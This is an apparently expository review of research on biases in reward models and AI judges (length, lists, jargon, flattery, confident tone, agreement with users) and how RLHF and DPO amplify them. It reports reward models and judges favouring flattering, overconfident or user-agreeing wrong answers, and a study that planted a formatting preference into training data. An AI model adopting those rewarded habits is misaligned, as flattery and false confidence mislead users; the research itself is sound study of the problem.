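Ratings can reveal raters' preferences only if raters have them, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings reflect no settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often forming a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater who must choose between two answers faces similar pressure to give an opinion.

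The researchers searched PRISM, an open dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale, for cases in which one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have applied different standards at different times, for instance by treating a neutral answer about Kanye West as balanced on one day and evasive on another. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most ratings in the dataset lack a basis.

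Ghafouri and colleagues use data about values and harm, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Choosing between two competent abstracts that differ in only a few words is much harder. If raters guessed at random, their guesses would cancel out and no word would be favored. But if they shared a shortcut, such as trusting the text that sounds more learned, its effect would add up across raters even if none of them cared about the words.

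The 52.4% average in Juzek and Ward's experiment could mean that nearly everyone had a very slight preference for the high-scoring abstract, or that four-fifths of the raters guessed while the rest chose it 62% of the time. Showing the same people the same pairs again a week later, with the order reversed, would help distinguish these cases, because raters with a real preference would tend to repeat their choices.

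## What reward models and AI judges score highly

A reward model gives every answer a definite score, even when a human rater would have no preference between two answers. To find which stylistic features raise that score, researchers change one feature of an answer without changing its content, then score both versions. They can test an AI judge the same way by having it pick between the two versions.

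*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example scored by an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. A correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a predicted 54% chance that a rater would choose the longer wrong answer over the right one. The added words are a present participial clause, a construction that Reinhart and colleagues found GPT-4o overuses. One example can't show that reward models favour such clauses in general, but a reward like this one would encourage them.

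### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues' benchmark runs this kind of test on about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, both detailed and formatted in Markdown (headings, bold text and lists). It then stripped the formatting from each answer to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one. Three versions of each answer give nine pairs:

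| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the correct answer higher. If it ignored style, its accuracy would be about the same in every cell. If it responded only to length and formatting, it would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong, and it would be guessing on the Normal ones. High accuracy on Easy pairs can therefore come from a bias towards long, formatted answers rather than from good judgement.

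Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, later trained another on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and ran the same benchmark. These are some of the results, as percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
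| Gemma 2 9B, trained by Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, but it did worse than chance on Hard pairs, where the correct answer is the plainer one. On Hard maths pairs, it chose the correct answer only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a scorer, had the opposite bias and did best on Hard pairs. Reward models have improved since 2024. Wang and colleagues describe a newer series, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, as the most resistant so far to the influence of length and formatting.

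The grid does not hold content perfectly constant. In the chat prompts, the detailed correct answers average 351 tokens and the concise ones 40, which must leave out a lot of information. A reward model that chooses a long answer with one error over a very short correct answer may be responding partly to the extra information. The detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens, so even the Normal pairs are not fully matched in length.

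Some evidence suggests that these scores matter for the models trained on them. Liu and colleagues compared four language models, each trained with reinforcement learning against a different open reward model. The better a reward model did on Hard chat pairs, the less its language model's benchmark results depended on length and formatting. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

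### Where reward models and people disagree

RM-Bench counts every choice of a wrong answer as a mistake. But when both answers are correct, readers may share a model's preference for lists, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected human votes. They used the double-rewriting method to strengthen one of five features in an answer: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions. Three people compared each pair, and the majority vote determined the human preference. The researchers themselves voted on the vagueness pairs, whose questions required knowledge of language-technology research.

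Four open reward models gave the more structured answer a higher score 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But the models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models' scores differed from the human majority's choice more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and 39.4% of the time on average across all five features.

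Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the same pairs. They picked the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Some of this may come from the training data. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern for length, with the longer answer winning 56–63% of comparisons across open preference datasets.

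In the Skywork data, the answer with jargon wins slightly more often than it loses, but when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with jargon only about a fifth of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary data occur together with others that the researchers did not control, so raters may have chosen these answers for other reasons. A reward model can then learn to reward jargon even when raters would prefer answers without it.

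These percentages measure how often one answer scored higher, not how much higher, so a large share of wins can reflect a small but consistent bonus. For example, if a reward model learns that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of the time, it will score the longer answer about 0.2 points higher in every such pair and therefore favour it 100% of the time.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, estimated the size of such bonuses in reward points. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in 160,800 preference pairs, released by Anthropic, for 19 features such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted a regression:

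reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × 1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not) + error

Each feature's β, which the researchers call its feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The researchers compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, an earlier one that had not trained on Anthropic's pairs and a later one that had. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For two answers that differ only in eloquence, the predicted chance of the eloquent one winning therefore fell from 80% to 69%. The earlier version had trained on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, so the large bonus for eloquence did not originate in Anthropic's data.

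The regression can't fully separate eloquence from clarity or completeness. Revel and colleagues also had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and the only significant cause was a change in how positive the text sounded. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect in this test.

### Biases that vary from one reward model to another

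Efforts to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 words, plus a version of the correct one that a language model had expanded to about 477 words. An older reward model from OpenAssistant preferred the short correct solution to the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, but preferred the long correct one 83.7% of the time. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the short correct solution 81.2% of the time and the long one only 56.2%. The three other recent models also did worse with the long version.

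People might also find 477 words too many for a school maths problem, but a reward model that chooses a wrong solution because it is shorter has replaced a bias toward length with a bias toward brevity. A language model trained against it would be rewarded for brevity, so training with reward models does not inevitably produce long-winded writing.

A confident tone earned higher scores more consistently. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones, the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers to a maths question were wrong, the four newer reward models favoured the hedged one less than 6% of the time, though admitting doubt would have been more honest. All five reward models also tended to reward agreement with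 the user. On questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, it favoured a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it.

The same study looked for biases towards the styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how predictable 4,800 answers by 24 models were to ten open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. An answer full of clichés is predictable to all ten, so for each model they subtracted the median predictability under the other nine. The difference shows whether an answer is unusually typical of that model. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

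All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest of these accounts for about 14% of the variation in how the answers rank, but the average correlation across all combinations was only about 0.1, which accounts for about 1%. Three recent reward models gave lower scores to answers typical of the older Llama 2 7B chat model, while the oldest reward model gave them higher scores. The reward models did not always favour the style of the language model they were built from. One built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with that model's style and 0.17 with Llama 3.1's.

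These correlations may partly reflect differences in quality, since subtracting the median removes general predictability but not quality. Fein and colleagues could not test the styles of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the method needs token probabilities that the companies do not release. Still, if developers train several models against similar reward models, the trained models could drift towards the same model's style even if their training data contains none of its text.

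### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single Mandarin sentence pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), across model output, reward models, AI judges, training stages and preference data. Chinese readers complain about this pattern in chatbot prose, much as English readers do about its English counterpart.

The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models (versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen) and compared the responses with human writing, which included answers from medical and general question sites, exam responses and student essays. People used the pattern 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, averaged over four types of task. The models used it 2.5 (GLM) to 9.2 (DeepSeek) times as often. The human figure depends on only 38 uses, and people were responding to different prompts. However, the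 search of the human texts counted some forms that the search of the model texts did not, which if anything understates the gap.

To decide whether each use was needed, the researchers applied a series of tests in a fixed order. They first looked for three kinds of defect: whether the sentence contradicts the facts or itself, whether it attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, and whether it disrupts the reader's understanding in some other way. Any of these makes the use defective. If there was no defect, they asked three more questions:

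- Does the sentence really reject X and put Y in its place?
- Does the context give a reason to bring up X?
- Does rejecting X settle something that is still open?

A use that passes all three is substantive, meaning the passage needs it, and any other use is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. In one of the paper's examples, an answer blames a slow computer on "not the CPU, but disk I/O". The contrast is useful if the user has already upgraded the CPU without success, but unneeded if nobody has mentioned the CPU or the answer has already ruled it out.

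Of 307 contrasts written by the models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% were optional and 1.3% were defective. About half of the optional ones rejected an idea that nothing in the context had raised, and most of the rest repeated a correction that was already complete. Of 33 contrasts written by humans, 63.6% were substantive and 33.3% were optional. Because the human sample is so small, the difference between the optional shares is only about two standard errors. If these shares held for every model, the models would produce unneeded contrasts at about 4 to 15 times the human rate, and needed ones at about 2 to 7 times. The models therefore add more pointless contrasts than humans do, and also set up more situations in which a contrast makes sense.

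Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model texts, and people then checked the labels. Two people with linguistics training independently labelled 100 cases and chose the same one of the three main categories in 77% of them. The paper reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.077 and describes it as moderate, but that value would be barely better than guessing. If the annotators used the categories in about the same proportions as the full sample, 77% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.55, so 0.077 may be a misprint. An AI system also labelled the human texts, but nobody reviewed those labels.

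Peng and colleagues used five open reward models to score each original answer and edited versions of it. One edit reversed the order to "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and another kept only Y. Among optional uses alone, three of the five models still scored the original order higher than the reversed one in 68% to 77% of untied pairs.

A general difference in quality could explain such a result, so the researchers had another language model grade the versions on up to 24 aspects of quality and kept only the pairs with identical grades. This smaller set includes both needed and unneeded uses:

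| Reward model | "Not X, but Y" higher | "Y, not X" higher | Tied | Share of untied pairs won by "not X, but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 | 10 | 11 | 78% |
| Skywork | 30 | 11 | 26 | 73% |
| OffsetBias | 38 | 14 | 5 | 73% |
| ArmoRM | 24 | 20 | 13 | 55% |
| InternLM2 | 16 | 28 | 23 | 36% |

Three reward models clearly favoured the familiar order. ArmoRM's split was close to even. InternLM2 favoured the reversed order, though a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore determine whether training encourages the pattern.

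Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also judged the versions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 a weak preference for the original. When nothing in the context had raised X, Claude's average was 0.630 against the version with only Y and 0.563 against the reordered one. GPT's averages were 0.519 and 0.517, much closer to a tie. Neither judge scored the original higher when the passage needed the contrast. The differences between needed uses and those with no basis in the context were at most 0.005, and every confidence interval included zero.

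One answer in the study, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, attributes the title "not" to his having finally won "but" to two decades of effort that led to redemption. Nobody had claimed that the title was only about winning. An AI judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

### The pattern across training stages

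Peng and colleagues also gave the prompts to 12 checkpoints from five open model families, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ten of the 12 used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate, and the highest rate was 1.41. The evidence about training stages therefore comes mostly from models that use the pattern less often than the commercial models do.

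The pattern was more common after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and its rate rose again after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints. Per 10,000 characters of any kind, the rate rose by 0.02 at SFT and 0.15 at DPO for Tülu 3, and by 0.08 and 0.12 for OLMo 2. But OLMo 2's rate fell at SFT if answers that hit the length limit were excluded. In MiMo, another of the five families, a good part of the rate came from a few answers that repeated the pattern many times.

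The preference data offers little direct explanation. Among about 272,000 pairs in the DPO data for Tülu 3, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the pattern. For OLMo 2, the figures were 253 and 200 out of about 377,000 pairs. The two collections share most of their prompts, so they are not independent evidence. In both, the gap disappeared after adjusting for length and for how much of each answer was in Chinese, so it apparently arose because preferred answers were longer or had more Chinese text.

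If DPO does increase the pattern, it may do so indirectly, for example by encouraging a more emphatic register or carrying over a habit from English. None of this explains why the commercial models use the pattern so much more. They are newer than most of the open ones, and outsiders can't inspect their training. The study did not retrain any model with the pattern removed from its data.

### Do judges acquire a taste for predictable writing?

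If post-training makes a model's prose more predictable, it might also make the model favour predictable prose when judging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. The checkpoint from each training stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family's models.

Training made the models' own stories more predictable, as measured by average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity). When scored by a base model from the other family, stories by the trained OLMo 2 checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising than those by the OLMo 2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of it came at SFT, and DPO added nothing further.

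The models' judgments changed very little over training. The researchers asked each checkpoint which of two stories was better and estimated how its choice depended on the difference in predictability, holding length constant. For an average pair, the OLMo 2 base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story, and the fully trained version about 2.8 points. Zephyr moved slightly towards the less predictable story. The data can't rule out some growth in the preference for predictable stories, but the researchers estimated that this growth was at most about 5 points, even for pairs with unusually large differences.

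So post-training did not give these judges much of the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings. However, the test used only ten story prompts, and the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so the effect of predictability could not be separated from that of other changes during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make better pairs, all from one model at one stage, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six, so a judge with the same preference could be correctly choosing the better story.

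Training had a larger effect on other habits. When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges gave more weight to length than their base models did, and the fully trained ones were more influenced by which story came first. As a basic check, the researchers also paired stories with copies whose words had been shuffled. Every checkpoint chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, the two base models passed but every trained checkpoint failed, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the shuffled copy 87% of the time.

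### What this means for AI feedback

Developers who use AI feedback train on an AI judge's choices in place of human preference labels. A single judge brings the same biases to every pair, so collecting more labels from it does not reduce them. Claude favoured unneeded contrasts several times as strongly as GPT did, so the choice of judge could affect the style of a model trained on its labels. So far this is an inference, because neither Peng and colleagues nor Nik Khah and Bahreini trained a model on their judges' choices.

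The judge's instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could classify contrasts as needed or unneeded when Peng and colleagues gave it their tests, although people had to check its labels. The same model did not take the distinction into account when it acted as a judge with a general rubric covering correctness, relevance and concision. A rubric that included whether each contrast was needed might produce different preferences, but the researchers did not try one.

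Asking a judge to assess a named quality, such as creativity, can also produce unreliable labels. A developer who wants livelier fiction might have a small trained model choose the more creative of two stories. With the judges in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, the choice would depend partly on which story was longer and which one the judge saw first.

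## How optimisation turns small preferences into habits

A slight preference in a reward model can become a strong habit in a language model trained on it. The strength of the habit depends largely on how heavily the developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. For an ideal training run, a short formula gives the exact result. Experiments on open models show that real training shifts the model in the same direction, although the shift can be much smaller than in the ideal case.

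### From a reward to a probability

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the model whose answers have the highest average value of

r − b × ln(new probability / old probability)

Here r is an answer's reward, the old probability is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and b is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a model has reached the highest possible average. If this quantity were larger for answer A than for answer B, moving a little probability from B to A would raise the average further. So the quantity must have the same value, c, for every answer. Setting it equal to c and rearranging gives

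new probability = old probability × exp(r / b) / Z

where Z = exp(c / b) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two answers:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / b)

Take a preference of 52.4%, the average that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts rich in a model's favoured words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers have some feature, and that the feature raises the reward by this amount:

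| Penalty weight b | Odds of the feature multiplied by | Answers with the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.9% |

When b is 1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1, which is also the ratio of 52.4 to 47.6. When b is 0.1, they grow by a factor of 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6.

These percentages are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly and ties all of it to one feature, although the abstracts in that experiment differed in many words. It assumes that the feature changes the reward by the same amount in every answer, that it is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores, and that training reaches the optimum. The evidence for the preference itself is also weak.

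The formula predicts only a small absolute increase for rare features. If one answer in 1,000 has the feature, a factor of 2.6 raises that to 2.6 in 1,000, and a feature that the starting model never produces stays at zero. But the rewards for different features add up, so their factors multiply. An answer with three such features would gain a factor of about 18 over an answer with none.

DPO aims at the same result. According to the formula, the reward gap between two answers equals b times the difference between their values of ln(new probability / old probability). DPO puts this in place of the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model:

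P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(b × [ln(new A / old A) − ln(new B / old B)])

Training then fits the new probabilities to the preference labels. If raters choose the answer with a feature 52.4% of the time, the best fit again multiplies its odds by exp(0.096 / b).

### How typicality bias sharpens a distribution

A bonus for lists favours one kind of answer. Typicality bias affects every answer, because every answer is more or less predictable. Zhang and colleagues put their version of the reward, true quality plus α times the log of the base model's probability, into the formula. If the base model is also the starting point, the result is

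new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/b) × exp(true quality / b)

An exponent above 1 shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.57, one of the researchers' two estimates, and b is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's probability rises to 97%.

That figure is too high, however. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, the whole-answer figure is 20 times the average, so α has to be 20 times smaller and the exponent falls to about 1.29:

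| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Exponent 1.29 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Exponent 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

Both exponents reduce variety, but only the larger one would make a chatbot keep telling the same joke. The derivation therefore shows that typicality bias reduces variety, but not that it causes most of the loss.

Much of the variety also seems to survive training. When Zhang and colleagues asked trained models for several responses together with their probabilities, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one response at a time. Models that were repeatedly asked to name a US state mostly gave the same few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, was asked for a set of states with probabilities, it gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in an open pretraining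 corpus.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

A different group, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a preference in training data and followed it through to a model's answers. They started with UltraFeedback, an open dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. After training reward models based on Llama 3 8B, they tested each on 200 pairs that differed only in the formatting:

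| Planted pairs, as % of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the largest amount in the table is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs are unusually clear examples, because the two answers differ only in formatting and the formatted one is always preferred. In ordinary data, the preference for formatting is mixed with everything else that distinguishes two answers.

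Ordinary data can have a similar effect, though. In an open collection of 700,000 preference pairs, 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold text. FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, gave the bold version a higher score in 95.5% of the test pairs. As with length, this high rate may reflect only a small but consistent bonus for bold text.

The simplest way to exploit such a bonus is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried this with the finished Llama 3 8B chat model and a reward model that had learned both planted preferences. As n grew from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold text alone had decided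 the score, eight candidates would have raised its share to about 99%. The bonus evidently affected the score much less than other differences between answers did, but it still changed which answers the reward model picked.

Training on the scores had a larger effect. The researchers took an SFT version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways, with the same reward model and about 60,000 prompts:

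| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, as in three-round DPO, the language model writes new answers as it learns, so the reward model keeps scoring the language model's latest habits. In one-round DPO, all the answers come from the starting model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the stronger habits to this difference.

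The formula suggests that three rounds had a larger effect than one partly because the researchers reset the starting point after each round, so the penalty measured only the latest change. In the worked example, three such rounds at b = 0.1 would multiply the odds by 2.6 three times, raising the feature from 10% of answers to about 66%, compared with 22.5% after one round.

Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. The PPO run began with a penalty weight of only 0.01. At that weight, even a tiny bonus for lists would put them in nearly every answer if training reached the optimum, but the run stopped with lists in 46.9% of answers.

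These results do not show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs, since the table has no run with an unbiased reward model. In a separate experiment, one round of DPO increased both kinds of formatting with every reward model, including the one trained without planted pairs. A team that included some of the same researchers had earlier trained this SFT model with several rounds of DPO, using a reward model built from ordinary preference data. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the table. Its training data differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the habit can form without planted pairs.

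### Length as an earlier example

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already seen this kind of amplification with length in *A Long Way to Go*. They used PPO to train open 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which is based on votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which uses artificially generated preferences.

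| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within groups, so nearly all of the overall increase came from longer answers.

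WebGPT's data showed the weakest preference for longer answers, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found a possible explanation in how the reward models learned. The models gave similar scores to both answers in most training pairs. The pairs they ranked correctly with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Length may have been one of the few patterns they could learn easily.

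The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The comparisons came from AI judges, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

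Tripling the penalty weight from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as expected from the formula, but barely changed the length on the other two datasets. These models are old and small by current standards, so the percentages apply to an early form of RLHF.

### Stories that become more alike

*Narrative Flattening* looks for a loss of variety in fiction that is broader, and harder to count, than changes in formatting or length. The researchers cut off human short stories at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of their length and had four checkpoints of the open OLMo 32B model write five continuations from each point. They used 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 from guided writing workshops (the Tell Me a Story collection), and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They compared each continuation with the rest of the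 original story.

For the *New Yorker* stories, the results were:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in style between continuations (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

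The first row uses style embeddings. The second measures how much the change in meaning from one sentence to the next varies in size, and it is low when a story moves in even steps. An automatic classifier produced the emotion figures.

Style variance fell by far the most during SFT, before any preference training. The base model had been six times as varied as the human authors, so much of this drop removed excess variety, and the SFT model ended up closest to the human level. DPO then reduced the variance to about half the human level, and RLVR changed it little.

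The step from base to SFT also involved a change of prompt. The base model received only the story so far, while the other checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue in the same style. To estimate the effect of the instruction, the researchers added it to the base model's prompt as plain text. They recalculated the style variance on a matched set of stories, which is why these figures differ from those above:

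| Variance in style (human = 1) | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, story only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

With the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone reduced the base model's variance from three times the human level to below it. With the other two sources, the instruction made almost no difference, and the base model was no more varied than people to begin with. On StoryStar, SFT increased the variance, and all of the loss occurred during DPO.

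Short continuations also inflated the base model's variance. On *New Yorker* stories, its continuations averaged 12 sentences, compared with 32 for the SFT model, and an average over fewer sentences is noisier. When the researchers standardised every continuation to eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50, and the SFT and DPO variances fell to 0.44 and 0.27.

One model might be expected to vary less than many authors, so the researchers also compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. These varied 83% as much as the base model's after SFT, 37% as much after DPO, and 43% as much after RLVR, so DPO reduced variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety of meaning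 at SFT, so this pattern isn't universal.

The finished model also wrote in much the same style whatever text it was continuing. On the study's scale of stylistic distance, human texts from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the finished model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart.

Some of this could be considered good editing, since the base model's fiction was overwrought, with nearly twice the human share of emotional sentences. The researchers argue that post-training went past the human level and left the stories too muted. They say the finished model is further from human writing on emotion than the base model was, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences. The share of sentences with surprise, curiosity or conflict was 38 percentage points above the human level in the base model and 20 points below it in the finished one.

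Tests of other open models partly support the OLMo findings. Post-training reduced the share of emotional sentences in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with all three story sources. Style variance fell with every source for Gemma but rose for Llama with the workshop and StoryStar stories. None of these base models varied more in style than the human authors, so the extra variety in OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations may be specific to that model.

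*Narrative Flattening* doesn't identify a reward that caused these changes. The researchers did not examine the training data in enough detail to do so, and they list several possible causes, including raters who favour conventional writing, task-oriented prose in the SFT data, and the reward used in RLVR. Typicality bias could explain the loss of variety at DPO, but so could other biases in the preference data.

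### Replies that stop matching the user's English

Post-training can also make a model respond less to the way its user writes. Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and in formal and informal registers, keeping the content the same. They excluded from their counts any wording that a reply had copied from the request.

For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score for matching informal writing fell from 0.413 in the base model, prompted in a chat format, to 0.009 after DPO. The paper's summary table gives the base model only 0.023, apparently because it used a different prompt format, so the size of the total drop is uncertain. The comparison between SFT and DPO avoids this problem because both used the same format. DPO made models match informal writing less in all ten open lineages and British spelling less in nine. OLMo 2 still adapted to formal writing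 after DPO, though, with a score of 0.141.

Training can favour some varieties of English over others even when the replies look similar. The researchers took pairs of replies with the same content, one in Standard English and one matching the user's variety, and measured how much DPO raised the probability of the matching reply. After they adjusted for how probable each reply already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten lineages. The average difference was about 2% per token, which would compound to a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply.

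This result is less secure than the unanimous count suggests. The researchers designed the test after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two lineages. The test also compares spelling with features that include grammar, so it can't separate the effect of a variety's prestige from the effect of the kind of feature. The base OLMo 2 model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones, so post-training did not create that ranking.

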